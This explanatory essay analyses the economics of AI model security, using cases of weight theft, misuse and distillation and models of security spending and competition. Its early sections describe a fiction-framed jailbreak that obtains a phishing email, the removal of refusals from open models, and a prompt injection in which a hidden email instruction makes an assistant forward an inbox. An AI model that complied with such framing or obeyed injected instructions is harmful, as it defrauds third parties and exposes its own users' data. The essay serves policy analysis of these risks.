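# When Competitive Markets Underinvest in AI Model Security, and What Changed That for Software

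## What AI model security covers and who pays when it fails

AI model security means protecting AI models from theft, misuse, and attackers who use a model to target the people relying on it. Frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) do most of this work and pay for it themselves. How much they should spend is partly an engineering question and partly an economic one, because much of the damage from a failure can fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and a company in a competitive market has no obvious commercial reason to pay to prevent that damage.

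### Weights, safeguards and the ways round them

A modern AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that the developer starts with more or less random numbers and keeps adjusting them using an enormous body of text, until the model has learned, for example, that "four score and seven" probably continues with "years". Anyone who copies the weights has the model.

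Nearly all the expense of a model comes from producing its weights. In its study of how to protect weights, RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The study estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Someone who steals the weights pays only the running cost. Some developers release the weights of their models, called "open" models, for anyone to download and run. Others keep the weights secret and sell access over the internet, and their models are called "closed". Rescorla notes that all of the most capable models were closed as of July 2026.

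A model trained on much of the internet can write a fraudulent email as easily as a birthday invitation. Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using it for harm: training it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a fake message from a bank; filtering its inputs and outputs; and checking who holds an account. Each measure fails some of the time, so developers stack them across training, release and later monitoring, a practice that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth.

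A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its safeguards should block. It can be very simple. Rescorla reproduces one in which the user claims to be writing a novel about Bob, a very convincing employee of a ticket company, and asks what Bob might write to persuade Alice to email her credit card details in return for exclusive concert tickets. If the model complies, the user has a working phishing email. Users of an open model don't need a jailbreak, because they can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it until it stops refusing. Versions with the refusals already removed circulate widely.

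Prompt injection has a different victim, the model's own user. The attacker hides instructions in material the model will read. For example, if a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email and one message contains an instruction to send the rest of the inbox to a stranger, the assistant may do it. Success rates for such attacks fell as training methods improved in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, but nobody yet knows how to remove the risk entirely. According to Rescorla, the best current practice is to assume that the model will misbehave and to limit the damage it can do.

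Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. For example, a shop might put thousands of customer questions to a leading model, then train a small, cheap model on the answers. This is ordinary engineering when the leading model's owner permits it, but otherwise it is a way to copy a rival's capabilities without taking the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported unauthorised attempts by Chinese AI companies, and Rescorla puts the traffic from one of them, Moonshot AI, at more than 3 million exchanges. That is a small number compared with the more than 2 billion queries a day that OpenAI alone was reportedly answering in 2025. The companies also hid their queries by sending them through proxy networks and mixing them with legitimate ones.

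### Who guards and who loses

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, gave economists of security their standard way of analyzing such failures, which is to ask who can protect the system and who suffers if nobody does. His *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) argued that bad incentives explain insecurity at least as well as bad technology does, with cash machines as the main example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks grew careless and fraud spread. *The Economics of Information Security*, by Anderson and Moore, points out that British banks still spent more on security than American banks did.

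Anderson (2012), in *Security Economics*, traces the paper's ideas to a dinner in May 2000 with the economist Hal Varian, who suggested that liability rules had made the British banks lazy. He recalls that about 17 people heard the talk in December 2001; an earlier presentation that October drew a larger audience. The security writer Bruce Schneier was making similar arguments at the time, and in a 2006 essay, which appears in O'Reilly's *Economics of Security*, he wrote that he and Anderson had stumbled on the idea independently. Varian and Anderson then brought the scattered researchers together at Berkeley in May 2002. The programme of that first *Workshop on Economics and Information Security* (2002) included the question of whether we spend too little or too much on keeping hackers out. The workshop became an annual event, and WEIS's *previous workshops* page lists sixteen meetings up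 to 2017. Its participants went on to study software flaws, insurance, privacy and the costs of online crime.

Anderson's two questions have at least four different answers for AI models, depending on what goes wrong. The last column below adds a third question, who could be charged for better protection, because a developer can recover its costs only from someone who benefits from that protection and can be made to pay.

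| Failure | Who guards | Who loses | Who could be charged for protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The developer | The developer, and the public if the thief misuses the model | The developer, for its own share of the loss; for the public's share, only taxpayers |
| Misuse through weak safeguards | The developer | Mostly third parties | Almost nobody, since the victims are not customers |
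| Attacks on users through the model | The developer, and any firm that builds a product on the model | Customers | Customers, through the price |
| Distillation | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer, out of the revenue it protects |

When model weights are stolen, the developer bears some of the harm and outsiders bear the rest. The weights are worth a great deal of money, so developers have always had a commercial motive to guard them, as RAND notes. But a thief can run the model without filters or monitoring, and any resulting fraud or cyberattack harms people who had no part in the transaction. The developer also cannot take the model back. By RAND's count in 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its day, and arguably two, had already leaked permanently.

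The incentives look worst in cases of misuse. Alice, who receives Bob's email about the concert tickets, has no contract with the company whose model wrote it and no way to pay that company for stricter filters. Paying customers may dislike stricter filters, because these can also make models refuse harmless requests. Misuse also hurts the developer through bad publicity and perhaps attention from regulators, but this harm is probably small compared with what the victims lose.

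Attacks on users come closer to an ordinary question of product quality. A customer whose assistant gives away an inbox has every reason to pay more for a safer assistant, provided the customer can tell which one is safer. (The people whose letters were in that inbox lose as well, and they may not be customers.)

Underinvestment is least worrying for distillation, because the developer is protecting its own revenue. RAND groups distillation with theft, as one of 38 ways an attacker might obtain or imitate a model's weights. It has its own row here because the rival gets an imitation and most of the harm is the developer's lost business. If the imitation has weaker safeguards, some of the harm also falls on the public.

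### Private loss, external loss and underinvestment

The private loss from a security failure is the part of the damage that the firm itself bears, and the external loss is the part that falls on people other than the firm and its customers. Anderson retells Varian's example of a home computer owner who might happily spend $100 on software to protect the machine from attack, but would hardly spend $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. Customers' losses fall between the two categories because the firm bears them only to the extent that customers leave, negotiate a lower price or sue.

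Underinvestment means spending less on security than the level at which one more dollar saves society one dollar of expected loss, which is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. It can happen without stupidity or malice. Suppose a measure costs $1 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft of weights from 3% to 2%. A theft would cost the developer $80 million and outsiders $400 million. The measure would reduce the developer's own expected loss by only $800,000 a year, so a developer that counts only that loss turns it down, even though it would save society $4.8 million a year in expected losses.

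Now suppose the developer has already brought the chance down to 0.2%, and halving it again would cost $50 million a year but save society only $480,000. The developer should not spend the money. If a thief then gets in through the gap that remains, the developer has suffered a breach without having underinvested. Perfect security would cost more than it is worth, so some breaches will happen even to firms that spend the right amount. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily and still suffered severe breaches.

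A clean security record is also weak evidence. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The size of a security budget can mislead too, as the British banks showed. Overspending is also possible. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) warn in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that overly strict requirements could slow innovation and shut out small firms. To show that a firm underinvested, one has to show that it passed up an available measure that would have saved more than it cost.

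### RAND's five security levels

RAND proposed five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to measure how well model weights are protected, and defined each by the strongest attacker it should withstand. A follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), describes the attackers' resources in full and extends the scale from weights to research know-how.

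| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; an insider has less money but far more access |
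| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups on routine operations | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on their top priorities | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Each level includes everything below it. For each one, RAND lists the measures that experts thought would be the minimum. SL1 consists mostly of basic precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. At SL3, staff can reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard, and the developer keeps two independent layers of defence in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers and hardware that limits how fast data can leave. Because the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, this limit gives defenders time to notice a leak. SL5 requires eight layers and, outside production use, complete network isolation.

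The cost of security rises steeply with the security level (SL), and much of it is lost productivity rather than equipment. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. A first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security* followed in May 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*).

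The upper levels of the scale are less well supported than the lower ones. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND accordingly writes that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

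Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call their framework descriptive and leave each organisation to choose its security level by weighing its own costs and benefits. That weighing may leave out losses that fall on others. The scale also measures the protection of weights, so it is of little use for the second and third rows of the earlier table, and a developer could reach SL4 and still sell a chatbot that writes Bob's email.

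## Why a firm spends too little when others bear the loss

A self-interested firm spends on security until the last dollar spent saves it only a dollar. But part of the loss from a breach falls on other people, and no contract or price makes the firm bear that part, so it stops spending too early. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, uses this argument to warn of "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity by private firms. There are objections to each of the argument's premises, though.

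### What one more dollar buys

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information, such as a customer list. The vulnerability, v, is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. L is the damage from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that somebody attacks. A firm that does nothing therefore expects to lose vL. If it spends z, the attacker's chance falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm comes out ahead by

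(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it paid. Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the risk, but by less than the dollar before. The firm does best at the point where one more dollar avoids exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an attack on a developer's weights is certain, and its chance of success is S(z) = 0.4/(1 + 0.1z), where z is the developer's extra security spending in millions of dollars. With no extra spending, the attack has a 40% chance of success. The first $10 million halves that chance, and halving it again takes another $20 million. If a theft would cost the developer $250 million, each further $1 million of spending reduces its expected loss by about $10/(1 + 0.1z)² million. The developer stops spending when that reduction falls to $1 million, which happens when 1 + 0.1z equals the square root of 10. It therefore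 spends about $21.6 million, which leaves a 12.6% chance of a breach.

Now suppose the theft would cost everyone, including the developer, a total of $25 billion. The 10 in the formula becomes 1,000, and the best amount to spend is about $306 million, which leaves a breach probability of 1.3%. These figures are invented, but they show how far the developer's spending can fall short. The developer stops when its last dollar reduces its own expected losses by one dollar, even though that dollar reduces the total expected losses by $100. Spending another $285 million would avoid about $2.8 billion of expected losses, but the developer has no financial reason to do so.

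The table adds two cases between these extremes, which bear on the objections below.

| Loss the developer takes into account | Spending | Breach probability left |
|---|---|---|
| Its own $250 million | $21.6 million | 12.6% |
| $500 million, because bad publicity doubles its own loss | $34.7 million | 8.9% |
| $2.7 billion, because it also counts a tenth of everyone else's loss | $94.4 million | 3.8% |
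| The full $25 billion | $306 million | 1.3% |

### The 37 percent bound

Gordon and Loeb are best known for proving that, for two families of curves S, a firm should never spend more than 1/e (about 37%) of the loss it would expect if it did nothing.

In one family, S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. The example above uses α = 0.1 and β = 1, and the developer spends 21.6% of its expected loss of $100 million. The ceiling is 25% when β is 1, rises to about 30% when β is 2, and approaches 37% as β grows. In the other family, S = v^(αz + 1), so each further million spent removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. The best spending, as a share of the expected loss, is ln(x)/x, where x is the number of dollars of expected loss that the first dollar of spending avoids. This share is never more than 1/e.

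The proof assumes a risk-neutral firm, which cares only about average outcomes, facing a single threat that its spending cannot deter. It also assumes the firm already has some security staff and systems, so new measures carry no fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and public assets, and left open whether the ceiling holds whenever security spending has diminishing returns.

Gordon and Loeb's limit on security spending doesn't hold for every curve that meets their conditions. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs curves that meet them all and justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition, on how smoothly the curve bends, brings the figure close to 100%. His curves start from a threat that the firm can remove completely for a fixed sum, so it can make sense to pay nearly everything the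 information is worth. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou's *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) acknowledges these exceptions and credits two mathematicians, Lelarge and Baryshnikov, with extending the rule to many other curves.

Model weights fit the assumptions badly, because a fully isolated network is a large fixed cost and the damage from a theft might be catastrophic. More important, a developer can follow Gordon and Loeb's rule exactly and still underinvest badly, because the 37% applies to whatever loss the firm counts. The developer in the example would never approve more than $37 million under the rule, although $306 million is only about 3% of the $10 billion that everyone together expects to lose.

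Their second family of curves also implies that a firm may rationally give up on information that is very hard to protect. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending doesn't pay once the vulnerability exceeds about 70%. With ten times the loss, the same formula makes spending worthwhile up to about 97%. So a developer that counts only its own losses might sensibly spend nothing more on stopping a top state hacking group that it expects to get in anyway, while society would want it to keep trying.

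Fixed costs can also benefit the public. Suppose a single $50 million system would remove the whole 40% risk. Buying it saves the developer $100 million, so the developer buys it, which also protects outsiders for free and leaves no underinvestment. Model weights are probably different, because costs rise steeply between RAND's SL3 and SL5, leaving room for measures that are worth their price to society but not to the firm.

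### Do firms count only their own losses?

Real firms don't solve equations like these. Gordon and Loeb concede that there is no simple procedure for estimating the probabilities, and a guess can be too high or too low. Anderson, in *Liability and Computer Security*, expects managers to install just enough security to avoid being blamed for a disaster, and to ask auditors or consultants for advice partly to share the blame.

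A more hopeful objection is that owners and staff may care about harm to strangers. This seems quite plausible for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had founders who said they were worried about what the technology could do. In the table, a developer that counts each dollar of strangers' losses as ten cents of its own spends more than four times as much as one that ignores them. That is still less than a third of the right amount, and competition from rivals who care less may make even that hard to sustain, as the next section discusses.

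The claim that much of the loss falls on others is easier to support in general than for any particular AI model. One of the better measurements comes from LoJack, a hidden device that helps police find stolen cars. Because thieves can't tell which cars have it, it protects every car in the city. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) cites a study by Ayres and Levitt which found that people who installed LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit to society. Nobody has a comparable figure for model weights or safeguards.

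External losses from AI could also be smaller than they look. If a criminal could have got the same help from another model, the first developer's lapse caused little extra damage. Some of the developer's own losses also benefit other people, such as customers who can buy access at half the price from a rival that copied the model by distillation. The developer may therefore spend more on stopping distillation than is best for society, at least until copying becomes so easy that nobody will pay to train the next model.

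The argument also claims that nothing sends the loss back to the firm. In principle, the people at risk could pool their money and pay a developer to be more careful, but the future victims of a phishing campaign don't know they will be victims. Reputation has more effect, because a developer that leaks its weights may lose customers and recruits, and that damage is part of its private loss. But the damage would have to be very large to close a gap like the one in the example, where doubling the developer's loss raises its spending by only $13 million. It also depends on the public finding out what happened and whose model was involved.

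Courts also have trouble tracing a loss to its source. Kunreuther and Heal cite the 1988 bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, after which experts needed many months to work out which bag had held the bomb and where it came from. Even when a court can identify who caused a loss, it cannot collect more than that party owns. Ordinary insurance doesn't help much either, because an insurer covers its own client's losses, whoever caused them, and has no reason to charge the client for damage the client causes to others.

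Customers have more leverage over a firm than strangers do because they can leave, but that may not be enough. In the Bank of Canada's *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a theoretical model last updated in 2024, firms underinvest in security because clients cannot see how much the firms spend on it.

So the argument still holds as a claim about incentives. A developer whose failures mostly hurt strangers has less reason to protect them than it would if it paid for the damage. How much less depends on facts that are mostly unavailable for AI.

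### What the cash machines can show

Anderson traces American banks' obligation to pay for disputed withdrawals to the case of Dorothy Judd, who denied making withdrawals that Citibank had charged to her account. The judge ruled that Citibank could not rely on the claim that its systems were infallible, because no customer could meet that burden of proof. Since then, an American bank has had to refund a disputed withdrawal within 30 days unless it can prove attempted fraud. False claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, although British bankers said that such a rule would bring an avalanche of them.

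British banks went on telling customers that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had robbed them. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, found a lot of carelessness behind these denials. A bank clerk issued an extra card on the account of a woman in Hastings and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank didn't believe her, and the theft came to light only because the clerk had an attack of conscience. Another bank stopped requiring two people to control unissued cards and PINs, supposedly to save money, and its losses rose tenfold. A third kept printing full account numbers on receipts years after a thief in New York had used such receipts to help steal over $80,000. It stopped in 1992, after Anderson demonstrated the method on television.

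The British banks were careless, but they had better equipment. They bought special hardware to protect PINs, while most American banks encrypted PINs in ordinary software. Anderson argues that the British banks wanted the hardware as evidence against customers' claims. American banks could gain from it only if it reduced fraud, and most didn't think it was worth the money.

This is good evidence that who pays for a loss affects what security spending is for, but poor evidence that shifting losses onto others makes a firm spend less, since the British banks spent more. Anderson drew on court cases, published reports and interviews with former bank employees and criminals while working as an expert for customers suing the banks. He did not compare matched fraud rates for the two countries, which also differed in other ways.

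The people who lost money were also the banks' customers, who could see that it was gone and could complain or sue. If banks could ignore them for years, an AI developer should find it even easier to ignore strangers. The developer might likewise spend some of its security budget on measures that mainly help it deny blame.

### When another firm's weakness spoils the return on care

In the examples so far, a firm that pays for protection gets it, but Kunreuther and Heal study cases in which it doesn't. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but it may also load bags transferred from an airline that screens nothing. The Lockerbie bomb traveled from Malta through Frankfurt to London, where it reached the Pan Am flight.

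In their example with two airlines, an explosion costs the victim 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, a transferred bomb may destroy the plane anyway, so screening saves only 180, which is less than it costs. Both airlines may therefore screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither may, at an expected cost of 280 each. Each would prefer that both screened, but neither wants to screen alone.

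This problem and a plain external loss need different fixes. An airline in this position needs only an assurance that the other will screen bags too, and a trade association could provide it by telling its members to refuse bags from airlines that don't screen them. The same assurance would do little for the victims of a phishing campaign, because a developer that bears none of their losses gains nothing by protecting them, even if every other developer does.

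Computer networks are a harsher case than airlines, because one infected machine can infect all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that as the number of unprotected machines grows, the benefit of protecting one more against outside attack shrinks to nothing. In their model, a neighbour's sprinklers make one's own more worthwhile, though Anderson and Moore, describing the model in *Information Security Economics*, write that a neighbour who installs sprinklers makes other people in the building less likely to do so. Vaccination is the example in which people can relax because others have taken precautions.

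AI developers depend on one another's care mainly through shared suppliers. A developer that rents its computers benefits less from its own precautions if the cloud company is careless, and a weakness at that company may expose several developers at once. One developer's security can also divert thieves to its rivals, as a house with a visible burglar alarm sends the burglar next door. A thief who finds one developer too difficult may try another with a similar model, in which case some of the first developer's spending moves the theft elsewhere without preventing it.

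### Three kinds of joint defence

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian, who helped Anderson start the field, asks what happens when several people's efforts combine to protect one system. He compares them to people defending a city with a wall. In the total-effort case, the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined work. In the weakest-link case, an enemy will come over at the lowest point, so only the builder who does the least work matters. In the best-shot case, there are several walls, and only the highest one counts.

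Each defender weighs the cost of effort against the benefit of a secure system. When security depends on the defenders' total effort, the defender with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work and the others free-ride. Even that defender does too little, because it ignores what the others gain. The same happens in the best-shot case, where security depends on the greatest single effort. An AI example might be one developer working out a new training method against prompt injection and publishing it for everyone to copy.

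In the weakest-link case, nobody has a reason to do more than the least motivated defender. Varian finds that defenders with the same costs and benefits can still settle on exactly the right amount of effort, since each knows that slacking would weaken the whole defence. When their costs differ, however, each extra defender adds another chance of a very weak link, so the system gets less reliable as it grows.

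A single company controls most of the defences around its model weights, so it can free-ride only on its suppliers. Protecting the weights resembles a weakest-link problem when a thief needs only one way in. Where the company has built independent layers of defence, the thief has to get through all of them, so security depends on something closer to total effort. Across companies, a thief who wants a particular model has to beat the developer that owns it, while one who would accept any model of about the same ability will go to whichever developer guards its weights worst.

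Misuse fits the weakest-link case much better. Suppose three developers offer models that can all write a convincing phishing email, and they spend $10 million, $20 million and $50 million on safeguards against it. A criminal who tries all three gets the email from the one that spent $10 million. The extra money the other two spent doesn't prevent that crime, though they may have other reasons to spend it, such as avoiding bad publicity. Open models make the problem worse because users can remove their safeguards.

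Varian's optimistic result doesn't carry over to misuse. The defenders in his model bear the loss when the system fails, whereas the victims of phishing are mostly people outside the firms that develop the models. So three identical developers could match each other's efforts and still all do too little.

The chain includes only models that can help with a given crime. Many can write a phishing email, but perhaps only one or two can help with something much harder. While only one developer has a model that can help, its safeguards have their full effect, because criminals have no other model to turn to until a careless rival catches up.

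## Whether competition raises or lowers spending on security

A careless rival that catches up can undo a careful developer's work on safeguards. People who worry about competition usually have a broader concern, that a firm with rivals will skimp on security to keep pace. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* warns that the pace of development can push developers to put speed ahead of managing risk. But competition also lets customers switch vendors, and a vendor that fears losing customers has a reason to protect them. Economists have found both effects in software.

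### Why it can pay to ship first

Many software products have a network effect: each user gains as more people use the product. Programmers write for the operating system with the most users, and their programs attract more users. Switching costs then keep those users in place, since anyone who leaves must buy new programs, convert old files and learn new habits. A small early lead can therefore grow into a lasting monopoly, and a vendor that delays release by six months to look for flaws may find few customers left. Anderson argued in 2001 that this made it rational to ship a product on Tuesday and get it right by version 3, a habit that people often blamed on Microsoft.

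August and Niculescu (2013) point out that an early release also gives the product longer on the market before it goes out of date, and lets users find bugs that the company would otherwise have to pay testers to find. They quote Microsoft's Steve Ballmer, who credited users' error reports with helping the company remove more than half of the errors in Office XP.

A platform with more users is a more attractive target for attackers. *Cybersecurity and Platform Competition* (2019) uses a theoretical model to show that the resulting security concerns can let several platforms coexist where one might otherwise have taken the whole market.

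Network effects seem weaker for AI models than for operating systems. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a report gains little from other people using it, and a business can often send the same request to another developer's model. Switching may get harder as assistants accumulate a customer's files and connections to other software. So the software argument for shipping first probably applies only partly to AI.

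### Sell first, fix later

How early a vendor should ship also depends on what repairs cost. Arora, Caulkins and Telang modelled that choice in *Sell First, Fix Later* (2006). A software company writes a patch once and can then send it to every customer for almost nothing. A patch that costs $200,000 to write works out at $200 per customer for a company with a thousand customers, and two cents for a company with ten million. A carmaker has to pay for the repair of each car, so fixing faulty brakes in ten million cars at $100 each costs a billion dollars. The larger the market, the more sense it makes for a software vendor to release a buggier product early and repair it afterwards.

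Arora, Caulkins and Telang conclude that a monopolist ships software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Presumably this is because the monopolist can't charge customers for all they would gain from having the product sooner. An earlier version of the paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003), includes a second firm. The firm whose product customers value more always ships earlier than a monopolist would, and with more bugs, but it spends more on patching them. Competition can therefore make a product less secure at release and still leave customers better off.

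People who never bought the product may not be better off. If criminals can use the flawed product to attack them, delaying its release is worth more to society than to the vendor or its customers, and the best release date moves later.

The assumption that flaws can be repaired cheaply is realistic for some AI failures. A developer that runs a closed model on its own computers can add a filter against a new jailbreak for all its users at once, without waiting for them to install an update, although the filter may not stop the next jailbreak. But the developer cannot patch stolen weights, or copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. Selling first and fixing later might therefore be reasonable for a chatbot's filters, but it is a terrible way to protect the computers that hold the model's weights.

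### Do rivals make vendors more careful?

The answer may depend on how the firms earn their money, as de Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, argue. In their model two firms compete for customers, and hackers prefer the bigger target. The expected number of successful attacks on a firm is

h(1 − σ)²n

where n is the firm's share of customers, h is what a hacker gains per customer, and σ is the share of its flaws that the firm has fixed. Fixing half the flaws cuts successful attacks to a quarter, because fewer hackers try and fewer of those who try get in.

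In De Cornière and Taylor's model, when the firms charge for their products, the threat of attack softens price competition. A firm that cuts its price gains customers, but a larger customer base attracts hackers, which puts some customers off. Better security weakens this effect and intensifies price competition, so both firms spend less on security than would be best, sometimes even less than a monopolist would. When the products are free and funded by advertising, the firms can't compete on price. Security becomes a way to take users from the rival, provided that enough users pay attention to it, and the firms may even spend too much. An AI developer that charges for access is closer to the first case. The model includes only losses to the firms and their customers, so any losses to other people would add to the shortfall.

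Two studies measured how long real software vendors took to release a patch. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) compared flaws shared by many vendors with flaws shared by few, and found that vendors patched faster when more of their direct rivals had the same flaw. Vendors also responded when companies in other markets shared the flaw, which suggests that competition for customers was not the only reason. Perhaps the first company to patch shows attackers where to look, so the others have to hurry.

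Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browsers from 2009 to 2018 and found that vendors can patch faster when fewer firms hold more of the market, though the effect weakens when one vendor becomes too dominant. An earlier version, *The effect of competition intensity on software security* (2017), gives the size of the effect for 586 flaws that vendors patched between 2007 and 2016, when the number of browsers with more than 0.5% of the market varied between four and eight. Jo compared patching times across these years, adjusting for the type and severity of the flaw, the age of the software, the vendor, the date and whether the flaw became public on schedule.

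| | Arora, Forman and colleagues | Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Many kinds, 2000 to 2003 | Web browsers, 2007 to 2016 in the earlier version and 2009 to 2018 in the published one |
| Measure of competition | How many vendors share a flaw | How many browsers are in the market, or how concentrated it is |
| Main result | Patches come faster when more rivals share the flaw | With one browser fewer, patches come about 5 days faster, against an average of 100 days |
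| Complication | Companies that are not rivals matter too | The effect weakens or reverses for a dominant browser |

Jo explains the browser result with a model in which vendors give the product away and earn money from their users' web traffic. Users divide among the n vendors in proportion to how secure each browser is, except for a share B who never switch. Each vendor then chooses a level of security proportional to the square root of

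(1 − B)(n − 1)/n²

In this model, a single vendor puts no effort into security, because it has no rival to lose users to. Each vendor's effort peaks when there are two vendors and then declines as more enter, because each gains less by outdoing the others. Going from four vendors to eight lowers it by about 24%. If half of all users refuse to switch, it falls by about 29%, whatever the number of vendors.

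The five-day estimate from the browser data is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from less than one day to about ten. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because every browser faced the same number of competitors at any given time, so the 586 flaws provide at most 40 quarterly measurements of competition. This is also largely a study of one company, since about three quarters of the flaws were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer.

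The evidence on dominance is thinner still, because only 13% of the flaws were in a browser that held at least 40% of the market. One of Jo's two statistical methods implies that losing a rival shortened patching times by about 7% for an ordinary browser and lengthened them by about 21% for a dominant one. The other method shows a similar pattern, but too weakly to rule out chance. Publication may matter more than either competition or dominance. Flaws that became public on schedule were patched about 50 days sooner, though a quick patch is also one reason a flaw can be published early.

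The two studies are compatible, because a vendor may patch faster when its rivals are fixing the same flaw and still put less effort into patching when it has only a small share of the market to win. Neither result supports a general rule that competition makes vendors neglect security.

### What patch speed leaves out

Neither study measured how secure the software was at launch, so a vendor that ships a thousand flaws and fixes each in a week looks better on these measures than one that ships ten and fixes each in a month.

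In the 2003 version of their paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang show that spending on patches and releasing early reinforce each other, because a vendor that can repair its product quickly takes less risk by shipping it sooner. Fast patching could then be a sign that the product was less secure at release. If competition encourages both early release and spending on patches, a study of patching times would detect the faster repairs but not the lower initial security.

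A patch also protects only the people who install it. Jo mentions the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals in England through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The browser data leave out flaws that vendors never patched and flaws that attackers found and kept to themselves.

For an AI developer, the nearest equivalent would be the time it takes to block a newly reported jailbreak. Consistently short times would be almost no evidence of how well the developer guards its weights, and only weak evidence of how many jailbreaks worked on the day of release.

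### One AI provider and several competing clients

Many people use an AI model through a company that didn't develop it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which a single provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that each run a chatbot. Sometimes a chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, which damages the agency's reputation or leads to penalties. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training to make such accidents rarer.

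The provider first decides how much safety training to do. Each agency then bargains with it separately over the fee for using the model. Next, the agencies decide how much training to add with their own data, which improves only their own chatbots. Finally, they decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy that amount. The cost of accidents falls as training increases, following one of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb used.

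An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and sells more, partly by taking customers from other agencies. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole hasn't gained them. So when competing agencies do any training of their own, they do more than would maximise the industry's total profits.

Tsoy also compares their choice with the one that maximises market welfare, which is industry profit plus the benefit that customers get from what they buy. The agencies exceed this benchmark as well if

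g²(m − 1) + g > 2

where m is the number of agencies and g, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how alike their products are. At g = 0.7, five agencies give 0.49 × 4 + 0.7 = 2.66, so the condition holds. Three agencies give 0.49 × 2 + 0.7 = 1.68, and it fails.

The table shows how far the agencies' safety training departs from each benchmark at g = 0.7, calculated with Tsoy's formulas. It assumes that doubling the training halves the avoidable cost of accidents.

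| Agencies | g²(m − 1) + g | Against the best level for industry profit | Against the best level for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.68 | 44% more | 3% less |
| 4 | 2.17 | 62% more | 1% more |
| 5 | 2.66 | 78% more | 4% more |

Adding competitors can make chatbots less safe. By the same formulas, going from three agencies to five lowers each one's safety level by about 13%, because each agency sells less and so gains less from lower costs. The level that would be best for industry profit falls by more, about 29%, so the agencies overshoot it by a wider margin. In Jo's model of browsers, each extra rival beyond the second also reduces what any one firm puts in. In Tsoy's model, however, a large enough number of agencies can reverse the decline, because the provider's training helps all of them at once and the provider's reward grows with their number.

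In the main version of the model, the provider bears no accident costs and gains from safety training only because agencies will pay a higher fee for a safer AI model. By the time it bargains over the fee, it has already spent the money on training. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it receives half of the gain it creates for the agencies, and its effort can fall by more than half. If the value of its training to the agencies grows with the square root of the amount, and the agencies also do some training themselves, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each bargains alone.

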